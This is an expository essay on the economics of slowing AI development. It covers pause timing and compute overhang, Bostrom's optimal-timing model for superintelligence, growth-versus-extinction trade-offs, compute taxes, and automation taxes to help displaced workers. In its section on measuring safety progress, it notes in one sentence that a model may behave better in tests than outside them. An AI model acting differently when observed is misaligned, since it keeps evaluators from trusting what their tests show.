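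Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion paper mainly about competition between labs, tries a lower starting danger of 25%. For labs that slow slightly from full speed, the value of a month falls from 0.083 to 0.017. Measured as a probability, the fall is smaller, from about 2.1 percentage points a month to 1.3, because a given cut in hazard saves more lives in expectation when survival is more likely. This case still assumes that a pause would cut the total hazard by the same proportion. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are only 5% to 10%.

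More productive safety research can strengthen or weaken the case for delay. Someone who thinks the research is hopeless can oppose slowing because an extra month would be useless or harmful. Someone who thinks it is going well can also oppose slowing, because labs would be fairly safe at full speed and an extra month could remove little danger. In Gan's scenario, doubling the research's productivity lowers the danger at full speed from 75% to 32%.

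### Finding out whether AI is dangerous

People can use the extra time to find out how dangerous systems are, as well as to make them safer. Suppose a new system is worth £100 to society if it is harmless and costs £300 if it is harmful, with a 20% chance that it is harmful. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × £100 − 0.2 × £300 = £20 on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefit of a harmless system to £90. If the wait reveals whether the system is harmful, society can choose to release it only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × £90 = £72 on average. If the wait reveals nothing, releasing the system afterwards is worth 0.8 × £90 − 0.2 × £300 = £12 on average, so it would have been better to release it at once.

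Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a case where society does learn about the risks by waiting, and where different sectors can adopt the technology at different dates. The best course in this case is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. They defend the link between damage and productivity by noting that misuse or loss of control would do more harm with more capable systems. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively suggest combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular sectors.

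Joshua Gans (2024), a different economist from Li Gan, also asks how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, but people in his model learn about the harms by using AI. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary in the journal *Economic Policy*, concludes that if nobody can learn about the harms during a pause, society should push forward unless it is very worried.

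In the example, suppose only use reveals the harm, and society can withdraw a harmful system after it has done £30 of damage. Releasing the system now is then worth £80 − £6 = £74, slightly better than waiting a year for the answer. But if withdrawal is impossible, a harmful system does the full £300 of damage, and the value of releasing now falls back to £20. Learning by using therefore suits harms that people can notice and reverse, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, but is very poorly suited to a permanent loss of control.

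A small trial can sometimes provide the information at less risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator choose between immediate release and a limited test, then use any test results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. This works only if the test is safe and shows what would happen at full scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and by using the technology, and give the example of a side effect that appears only after enough time has passed.

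Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans disagree about adoption, but their arguments conflict less when applied to development. A government could slow work on the next generation of models while letting people use the current one widely. Society would then learn from using systems whose harms it can probably reverse, and would have more time before systems arrive whose harms it might not be able to reverse. The AI Futures Project suggests something similar when it proposes that labs spend at least 70% of their compute serving outside customers.

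### What happens when a slowdown ends?

The table of pauses assumed that a lab would resume at its old pace, but chips and methods would keep improving while the lab waited. This accumulated potential for faster progress is called an overhang, and it could cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended. The blogger felipecalerof, who compared ways of slowing AI, calls this jump a "snap back".

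In Gan's scenario, an overhang could undo more than half of a one-year pause. Compute doubles every six months, so a lab that pauses for the first year resumes with four times as much. If it again spends half of that on research, Gan's formula implies that the takeoff period ends after about 23 months, compared with 18 without the pause and 30 with the pause but no overhang. The most capable system therefore arrives with five extra months of safety knowledge instead of twelve, and its hazard for a given speed is about 64% of the full-speed level instead of 36%.

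The jump also shortens the time spent with dangerous systems before the final one. If safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start adds 0.028 of state hazard while the lab waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, because the lab moves through the later stages faster. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. But this assumes that rushing doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If *z* is well above 1, the harm from catching up could outweigh the benefit of the pause. The AI Futures Project calls compute left unused under an international agreement "dry tinder", because it could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

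The problem is smaller if the restriction doesn't end all at once. After a year's growth in compute, a lab could follow its original path exactly a year late by using an eighth of its compute for research instead of half. A government that capped research at that share would preserve the full year's delay, and the lab could use the rest of its compute for safety or for serving customers.

felipecalerof's answer is to slow down during the "critical window", the range of capabilities where preparation achieves the most but the systems are not yet very dangerous. For misalignment, this might be when researchers can create and study milder versions of the behaviour they fear, and when AI can do much of the safety research. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens adds no time inside it. It may even shorten the window if the snap back is still under way. A useful slowdown has to begin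 before the window and last until extra preparation achieves little.

Nobody knows exactly when the window will open, and staying in it is risky. As the overhang grows, breaking through the restriction becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it. People may also steal or misuse the most capable models. felipecalerof thinks staying in the window without doing useful work could make things worse overall.

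Sources differ on whether it is better to slow down early or late. The AI Futures Project wants more of the slowdown to come late in the takeoff period, when AI systems can help with safety research. It criticises fixed limits on research compute because most of the time they add comes at low levels of capability. In Gan's basic scenario, a year's pause works best if it starts immediately, where it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the lab moves its research compute to safety and then resumes at the old pace.

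These answers rest on different assumptions about safety research. Gan also tries a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the earliest knowledge goes out of date. The best starting date moves to month 9.2, but a pause then cuts the probability by 47.9 percentage points, only slightly more than the 44.8 points from an immediate pause. On these numbers, pausing at all matters far more than the starting date, although Gan compares only dates within the takeoff period. A pause years earlier, like the one the Future of Life Institute's letter requested after GPT-4, could be worth much less if early knowledge goes out of date.

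The case for a late pause would also be stronger if the lab could switch off its most dangerous system. Gan's late pauses are risky because the current system keeps running throughout. A lab that went back to an older model would avoid much of the state hazard from running the current one, but it would lose the best system's help with safety research.

### Has extra time made AI safer so far?

Almost every result in this section depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and Gan writes that nobody has measured this. The reduction is hard to measure because there have been no catastrophes to count. Researchers can count smaller failures, but a falling failure rate wouldn't show how much hazard a month's work had removed, because each new model is both more capable and trained with newer safety methods, and a model may behave better in a test than outside it.

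People who work on AI have offered arguments instead. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects slower capability gains to provide another year or two for safety research and testing. Amodei also thinks current models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but "not a number a regulator can rely on". Gan also cites a 2024 article in *Science*, by Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers, which warned that safety research was lagging. Amodei and the article could both be right, since safety research can speed up and still fall further behind the systems it is meant to make safe.

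More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to the AI Futures Project. The letter is good evidence that many employees want slowing to be possible. But they could ask for these tools whether or not extra time has reduced the danger, so the letter is weak evidence that it has.

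Some decisions require only a rough idea of how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, a pause at the start reduces the danger as long as safety research adds more than about 0.0017 to *S* a month, a fiftieth of the rate that Gan uses. This threshold is low because the scenario assumes that the first systems are almost harmless, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By month 15.9, safety research must add the full 0.086 a month for a pause to avoid increasing the danger. Someone who thinks that today's systems already carry much of the danger should therefore want better evidence that safety research is productive before supporting a delay than someone who thinks that nearly all of the danger is still to come.

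The length of the takeoff period matters too. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sees empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but finds it less clear how much that would speed up capabilities. If the same danger occurred over nine months, each month would carry more state hazard, and the value of a month for labs slightly below full speed would fall from about 0.08 to 0.05. If the period lasted 36 months, it would rise to about 0.10.

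The members of the AI Futures Project are all confident that aggressive slowing would be good once AI could fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about slowing now. Some think slowing now would be clearly good in expectation, while others think it would be neutral or weakly good.

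## What is lost when AI arrives later, and who loses it?

Slower AI development would also delay AI's benefits, and some people would die before those benefits reached them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the risk of catastrophe and concludes that even a high risk is often worth taking if only people alive today count.

### The comparison with surgery

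Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to heart surgery, while people who oppose building it sometimes liken it to Russian roulette. A heart patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill them. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could improve it that much by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

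The first model is a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it goes well, Bostrom assumes that everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

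(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Bostrom has said he picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

### How long should people wait?

Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait then lowers it by 2 percentage points. But in Bostrom's next model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying from other causes during that year. Superintelligence would have had only an 80% chance of saving them, so the wait also lowers each person's chance of being saved by about 2 points. The best wait in this model is therefore only 8 months.

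In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *λ*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards and *λ* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. In the example, this threshold is 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to get there.

In Bostrom's model too, only a short wait, or none, is justified if safety research reduces the risk very quickly or very slowly. With a starting risk of 50%, people should launch AI immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, and wait 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year.

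The 8-month answer is sensitive to the assumptions. Every row in this table assumes a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year. The first four rows are Bostrom's, and the last two come from putting different numbers into his basic model.

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months |
| People discount future years of life by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| Discounting, and life after success is twice as good | none |
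| Discounting, better life, and each extra year adds less than the one before | 1.1 years |
| Basic model, but success adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360 | about 11 years |
| Basic model, but people die at today's actual rate | about 10 years |

The last row needs explaining. 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Bostrom uses 2.5% because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives people 40 years on average. But most real people are fairly safe now and will die towards the end of their 40 years, so the first years of a delay cost less than a third as many lives as the model implies. (The ten-year figure allows for the death rate rising as today's population ages.)

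### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the system they are worried about. One version of the model assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a stage on the way to superintelligence, is five years away and that safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system is ready but not yet in general use, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that.

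With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is about 9 months. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they should skip as much as possible of the five years it would otherwise take and then pause for 1.3 years, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If they skipped all five years, they would launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

A constant tax on research compute would do roughly the opposite of what Bostrom wants, because it would slow the approach to AGI. But the 70% and the 25% are assumptions, because the system doesn't exist yet and can't be studied. The pause also works only if the lab can keep the finished system from doing harm during it. When Bostrom doubles the ordinary death rate during the pause, to represent a more dangerous world, the best pause falls from 9 months to less than 4.

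Bostrom says the models don't support any particular policy by themselves. But he points out that taxes on data centres would probably slow AI even if governments adopted them for other reasons, so it would be useful to know whether slowing it is desirable.

### Who would rather wait?

People with little time left to live have the most to lose from a delay. In the basic model, with risk falling by a tenth a year, someone with five years to live should accept any risk below 65% at once, while someone with 60 years should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Everyone shares the same pace of AI development, so neither can have the date they prefer without imposing it on the other.

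Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable should also prefer AI to arrive earlier, because they have less to lose and more to gain. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore hurry more than one that counts everyone equally. Concern for relatives may not change this much, since grandparents might accept a delay to help their grandchildren, while the grandchildren might want to hurry to help them.

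The main exception is the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, while living far beyond 70 adds little. On that view, the young have more to lose from a failed launch and the old have less to gain from a successful one, so the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects this view and argues that extra years seem unattractive now because old people are so often ill. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, where more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

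### Objections and replies

In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the fraction of people who die. A reader in the paper's online discussion pointed out that the same arithmetic would even justify killing 97% of humanity for certain if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. The reader answered that the lottery is better than the gamble on AI for anyone who cares about the future, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. On this view, someone who finds the lottery monstrous should find the gamble at least as bad. The distinction between killing and allowing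 may excuse a government that fails to stop the labs, but it is a weaker excuse for the labs, which would be creating the danger.

Leaving out future people drew the most criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that the paper ignores them, along with much of what living people want beyond long and pleasant lives for themselves. Bostrom replied to similar complaints in the discussion that he doesn't endorse the narrow view all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately.

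The reader who objected to the 97% trade also tested how much the narrow view matters. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth a year, the best launch date gives people alive today an average of about 1,120 years each. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they should wait 11 years instead of 8 months. A fairly small concern for people not yet born therefore removes most of the reason to hurry.

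Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He guesses that the average person would think it mad to be asked to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. A seriously ill person might answer differently, and a long delay would also impose deaths on people who never agreed to it.

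Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In the five-year version, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary death rates had already fallen to those of a healthy 20-year-old when AGI arrived. One critic pointed out that the paper never estimates how likely such progress is. Bostrom gave no estimate in his reply, but said that progress has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If existing AI systems can do much of the medical research, a tax that slowed only the development of more capable ones would cause fewer deaths.

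### If future people count

Longtermists, who think the distant future matters enormously because so many people could live in it, reach almost the opposite conclusion about delay. Bostrom also wrote one of their founding texts, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which he estimates that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses the potential for at least ten trillion human lives.

Even on this argument, reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses everything. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The same paper already noted that people who care only about those alive today, or certain to be born, would have to balance safety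 against speed.

A longtermist can therefore more or less ignore the cost of delay, but doesn't have to favour slowing AI down. If a slower pace raised the total risk of extinction, a longtermist should want to go faster. The argument applies only to extinction and other permanent losses. A disaster that humanity recovered from in a century would matter far less.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* is among the critiques of *Astronomical Waste*. In the discussion of the 2026 paper, a reader made a similar case, saying that counting every potential person gives everyone alive today almost no weight.

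The usual rule for a public good is to add up what living people would pay for it, so future generations count only to the extent that living people care about them. Readers disagreed about how much that is. Some pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage, which are planned many decades ahead or more. Others replied that governments spend far more on current citizens, and cited a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way.

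### Growth against extinction

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for that wealth.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being stays below a ceiling no matter how rich the person gets.

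In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Jones made up the 1%. A year of life in America is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. Running the AI for another year therefore gains 10% of consumption, against an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, and society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

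If *γ* is 1, that takes 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If *γ* is 2, it takes 4.5 years, consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. If AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% chance of extinction each year, the cost is 12% from the start and nobody should use it at all, whether *γ* is 1 or 2.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

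| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth isn't worth much risk, because people are already fairly close to the ceiling. Halving the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200 in the model, is worth far more. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are both losses of life. So accepting a large risk is justified mainly if AI lengthens lives. Someone who expects AI to bring only growth should usually accept a delay that lowers the risk by a few percentage points.

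Like Bostrom, Jones finds that poor people have more reason to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them.

In Jones's model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls because more is at stake. But if AI halves the death rate, it rises to over 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones is comparing AI with no AI ever, though. If people could have a safer version in ten years, almost all of those later generations would still get their longer lives. Jones leaves safety research out of the calculations, and says it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing and, after correcting an error in the code in 2025, found that some pause was worthwhile in certain cases.

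### What do developers already count?

Large losses from delay do not by themselves rule out a corrective tax. Labs already have a reason to hurry because they want to sell medicines, software and advice. The tax should make them consider effects they would otherwise ignore, so only the benefits they ignore count against it. The £20 tax example assumed that labs take customers' gains into account, but a real lab looks at its revenue. Whatever users gain beyond the price they pay should therefore be subtracted when calculating *e*, the net harm to outsiders.

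Suppose a unit of research compute brings forward treatments worth £60 to patients but also creates £20 of danger, and the lab expects to collect £45 of the £60. The lab ignores the other £15 of benefit and the £20 of harm, so *e* is £20 − £15 = £5, and the best tax is £5. Subtracting the danger from the full £60 would suggest a £40 subsidy, but that counts the lab's £45 twice. Leaving out the £15 would suggest a £20 tax, which would lower welfare by £100. If the lab could collect only £25, the ignored benefit would be £35, and the best policy would be a £15 subsidy.

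Bostrom's argument is a demanding test of the case for a tax. Suppose superintelligence would prevent almost all deaths, and that labs ignore every life it saves. A month's delay then means about 5 million more deaths, or 0.06% of the world's population. For people alive today, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.06 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, where AI has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe at full speed, a month's pause at the start lowers that chance by about 3 points. That is 50 times the threshold, although not every catastrophe would kill everyone. But for someone who puts the total danger at 1%, and thinks a month of research removes a twentieth of it, the reduction is only 0.05 points, which is below the threshold. If they also accept Bostrom's hopes for medicine, they have a reason to want AI sooner.

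### Spillovers from AI research

Research often helps people who never paid for it. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If research at AI labs had a similar return and the labs collected little of it, the case for a subsidy would be strong.

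That estimate probably overstates the ignored benefits of AI research. It covers science in general, much of which scientists publish for anyone to use, while AI labs sell their results and can keep their methods secret. It is also an average, and the last dollar a well-funded lab spends may achieve much less.

Clancy also calculates how dangerous new technology would have to be before faster science did more harm than good. Forecasts from a tournament of experts and skilled forecasters put the danger well below that level. But Clancy says the answer may also depend on the value of the long-run future and on whether one believes the forecasters or the experts.

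Albrecht suggests two ways computing power might benefit outsiders. Chipmakers get better at making chips by making more of them, so today's buyers help lower prices for later ones. And a technology with many uses, such as electricity, lets other people invent things that its makers never thought of and can't charge for. Albrecht has doubts about the first, because Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, may keep most of what it learns.

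Both arguments apply to compute used for deployment as well as research. A chipmaker gets as much practice from making a chip used to answer customers' questions as from making one used to train a new model, and people can find new uses for existing models. A government could subsidise deployment for these reasons and still tax the development of more capable systems.

Knowledge that leaks from one lab to another helps the second lab improve its own models. This is a benefit if faster development is good for outsiders and a further harm if it is bad for them. Someone who thinks the pace is already too fast therefore can't count this kind of spillover as a reason for a subsidy.

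Even a small added chance of catastrophe can outweigh the benefits that AI research gives outsiders. A lab that wants to maximise profit will keep spending on research until the last dollar brings in just a dollar. If it collects half of what its research is worth, the last $1 billion it spends also gives outsiders $1 billion of benefits. Jones uses a value of about $10 million for an American life, which makes 340 million lives worth $3.4 quadrillion. The danger therefore outweighs this spillover if the last $1 billion of research adds more than a one in 3.4 million chance of killing every American. If the lab collected only a tenth of the value, the spillover would be $9 billion and the threshold about one in 380,000.

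Those probabilities are small, so anyone who thinks that slowing AI would noticeably reduce the risk of extinction should still want a tax, even if the spillovers are large. But someone who thinks that the pace doesn't affect that risk should want a subsidy because of the spillovers, unless faster development does enough other harm to outweigh them.

The ignored benefits may go disproportionately to poor people. A lab earns little from a treatment for patients who can't afford it, so it has little reason to hurry, however much they need it. Adding up what everyone would pay also undercounts poor people's gains, because they can't offer much. A government that cares more about a poor patient's gain than a rich patient's should give it more weight when setting the tax, or fund that research directly.

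## Does a slower pace help workers and institutions adjust?

AI can also harm outsiders by taking over the work they do for a living. Simon Johnson supports a compute tax and Casar proposes taxing tokens because of that concern, not because of the danger of a catastrophe. But in standard economics, losing a job to a machine is not by itself an external cost.

### Why a lost job is different from smoke

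Suppose a bookkeeper costs her employer £40,000 a year, and an AI system can do the job for £12,000. The employer replaces her and saves £28,000. She finds other work at £30,000, so she loses £10,000. Together they are £18,000 better off, because the books still get done and she now produces something else.

If she had kept her job by accepting a pay cut to £30,000, her employer would have gained the £10,000 she lost. Economists call this a pecuniary effect, or price effect, because the harm comes through a price, in this case her wage, and whoever pays that price gains. Factory smoke is different because the harm to the neighbours' health is not matched by better health for anyone else. A government that taxed every price effect would have to tax a new bakery for taking customers from the old one.

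This reasoning assumes that a pound is equally valuable whoever has it, that people can borrow when their income drops temporarily, and that the employer's choice affects others only through prices. Each argument for taxing automation depends on at least one of these assumptions being false.

### When it is costly to compensate the losers

A new machine's gains can exceed its losses and still be too small to compensate the people who lose, because redistributing money has costs. Suppose a machine raises owners' incomes by £120 and lowers workers' by £100. If the government could move money at no cost, it could take £100 from the owners, give it to the workers and leave £20 over. But taxes discourage effort and programmes cost money to run. If only 75p of each pound taken reaches the workers, making up their £100 would take £133, which is more than the owners gained. A different machine that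 raised both groups' incomes by £5 would then be the better choice, even though it would add only half as much to total income.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, develop this idea. They ask which innovations are good for workers, and find that it depends on whether the technology makes workers more productive, how much of the product's value goes to labour, and how poor the affected workers are. Steering innovation towards helping workers is worth more when the safety net is less efficient. It also becomes more valuable at first as technology makes labour worth less. Past a certain point its value falls, and the government should rely more on redistribution. (A small boost to wages does little for people who barely earn any.)

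*Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek's essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, is more about the direction of progress than its speed. Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with headsets that guide less-skilled workers through complicated tasks. Korinek would lower taxes on labour and perhaps tax technologies that only replace workers, but gives no general tax rate. Other options include judging publicly funded research partly by its likely effect on jobs.

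Technology that replaces workers is hard to tell apart from technology that helps them, which makes it hard to tax only the first kind. One firm may use a language model to help its bookkeepers while another uses the same model to replace them. A tax on the model's output would apply to both firms, and a tax only on replacing workers would require the government to know what each firm's staff would have done without the model.

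### Does each firm ignore the customers it removes?

Workers are also customers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a firm that lays people off gets the whole saving, while most of the lost sales fall on its rivals. The tax that would correct this is

tax per automated job = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*(1 − 1/*N*),

where *w* is the wage, *λ* (lambda) is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, *η* (eta) is the share of lost pay that they recover from new jobs or benefits, and *N* is the number of firms.

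In one of the paper's illustrations, an industry has seven firms, and AI can do a job for 30% of a worker's wage. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of any pay they lose. A worker who loses a £40,000 job is then £28,000 a year poorer and spends £14,000 less on those products. Her old employer loses a seventh of that spending, or £2,000, and its rivals lose the other £12,000. The best tax is therefore £12,000 for each job automated, which would double the cost of using AI. Without the tax, no firm gains by holding back alone, so firms automate so much that workers and owners both end up worse off than if all the firms had held back.

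The tax should last only as long as displaced workers earn less than they used to. If our bookkeeper's new job at £30,000 were typical, the tax would be about £4,300. If displaced workers ended up earning 10% more than before, the formula would give a subsidy of about £1,700. Spending the revenue on retraining could shrink the tax over time.

Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on profits would not change a firm's decision to automate, because the choice that maximises its profit also maximises the 80% it would keep after a 20% tax. A universal basic income would not change the decision either. It would support people's spending, but the next layoff would still remove just as much spending as before.

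The argument depends heavily on where owners spend the money they save. The basic model assumes that they spend none of their income in the industry. In the illustration, the effect would vanish if they spent half of the saved money there.

A deeper problem with the model is that it measures welfare by adding up workers' pay and owners' profits, which leaves out what customers save when prices fall. In the basic version, firms produce as much as before, and the price falls until customers buy all of it. The rivals' lost revenue is again a price effect, because their customers as a group save the same amount. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that lower prices bring gains their measure misses, but only when they discuss AI that raises output. A slump in spending does real damage if it leaves people and factories idle, but a central bank can respond by cutting interest rates. The lost-customer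 argument is therefore a weak basis for a tax as large as £12,000 a job.

### Buying time to retrain

A more modest case for a tax rests on how slowly people change occupations. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate that only 2.7% of American workers in disrupted routine jobs moved out of them each year. At that rate, it takes about 25 years for half of them to leave. Affected workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and did not recover until about 2025.

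Beraja and Zorzi (2024) show in *Inefficient Automation* how a price effect can become a real inefficiency when workers displaced by automation cannot borrow. Suppose a worker who expects to earn well again in five years would give up £150 then to have £100 now, but no bank will lend to her. A firm that can borrow at 5% treats £100 now as equal to £128 in five years. Both would gain if the firm automated later, paid her more now and recouped the extra pay later. Nobody offers that deal, but a tax that slows automation while people retrain has some of the same effect. This argument holds even for a government that doesn't care about inequality.

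*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) bases its case for a robot tax on a wish to redistribute. In its model, the government wants to help older workers who can no longer leave routine jobs, but it can see only what people earn, not what jobs they do. If it treats low incomes generously, skilled people can work a few hours and claim the same help. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups, which gives skilled people less reason to do this and makes it easier to help routine workers. If the government could identify those workers and pay them directly, it would not need the tax.

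The tax in their model ends when those workers retire, because a permanent one would encourage young people to train for jobs that are disappearing. Ending it may be hard, though, because each later government would face a new group of stranded routine workers and be tempted to keep taxing robots to help them.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2018) also want to reduce inequality, but they work from measured effects on wages and make few assumptions about how automation works. One study they use found that adding one robot per 1,000 American workers lowered wages by about 0.4% (Dizikes, 2022, *Should we tax robots?*). Werning says supporters of a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

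The best rates in these four models, as a share of what firms spend on automation, are all fairly low:

| Work | Problem that the tax eases | Best rate | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Older workers cannot change occupation | 5.1% in the first decade, then 2.2% and 0.6% | 30 years |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | 5%, rising to 7% | About 25 years |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers move to new jobs slowly | 7.5–10% in the first decade | Down to 1% after 35 years at the earliest |
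| Costinot and Werning | Robots widen the gaps between wages | 1–3.7% | No fixed end, but may fall as robots spread |

The gains are modest too. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the tax slows automation so that half of it is complete after 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of a 0.8% rise in consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.2%.

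All of these estimates come from studies of robots, or of routine jobs that declined over decades. If AI displaces people within a few years, the harm could be greater, because hardly anyone would have time to move. But a tax of a few percent might achieve little in that case. If the cost of having AI do a job halved every year, a 7% tax would delay each fall in cost by only about five weeks. On the other hand, AI may displace more professionals with savings, who need less help to get through a few years of low income.

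Governments also need time to adjust, and Korinek hopes that steering AI towards helping workers will let them build institutions for a world where work matters less. One idea is a "Seed Universal Income", a payment to everyone that would start small and rise automatically as labour's share of the economy's income fell. The extra time is useful only if governments use it, and a government that set up such a payment now would have less need to slow AI development later.

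### Cheaper ways to help

Many economists think governments should first stop favouring machines. PYMNTS reports that Erik Brynjolfsson suggests fixing the tax imbalance between workers and machines before taxing compute. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) measures this imbalance, putting the effective American tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. It draws on work by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that this bias has led firms to automate jobs that machines do little or no better than people.

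If they are right, equalising the tax rates on labour and capital would slow the least useful automation and make the economy more productive, so even people who expect no lasting harm to workers should want it. It might also achieve much of what a robot tax would. Rebelo and colleagues estimate that the effective tax on robots after America's 2017 tax reform was 1.8%, only about three percentage points below the rate they consider best for the first decade. Michel, who thinks the tax code already treats labour and capital about equally, would see no need for the change.

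Another objection is that the government can help displaced workers directly and leave firms to choose the cheapest way to produce. Korinek and Lockwood explain that, under fairly broad conditions, a progressive tax on earnings can redistribute as much as taxes on particular goods, with less waste. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, prefer to improve unemployment insurance. Both work for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low rates and broad bases. They warn against a special fund for people who lose their jobs to AI, because an American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade has reached few of those eligible. Proving that trade caused a particular layoff is hard, and proving that AI did would be just as hard.

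The difficulty of proving why a worker was laid off is also the best argument for an automation tax, which props up wages in the affected jobs without requiring that proof. Lehr and Restrepo find that a temporary tax is still worthwhile when the government also expands the safety net, as long as it can't target that help precisely at displaced workers. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that direct wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average worker in an automated job to help as much as their tax does. The total would be far more than America has budgeted for the trade programme.

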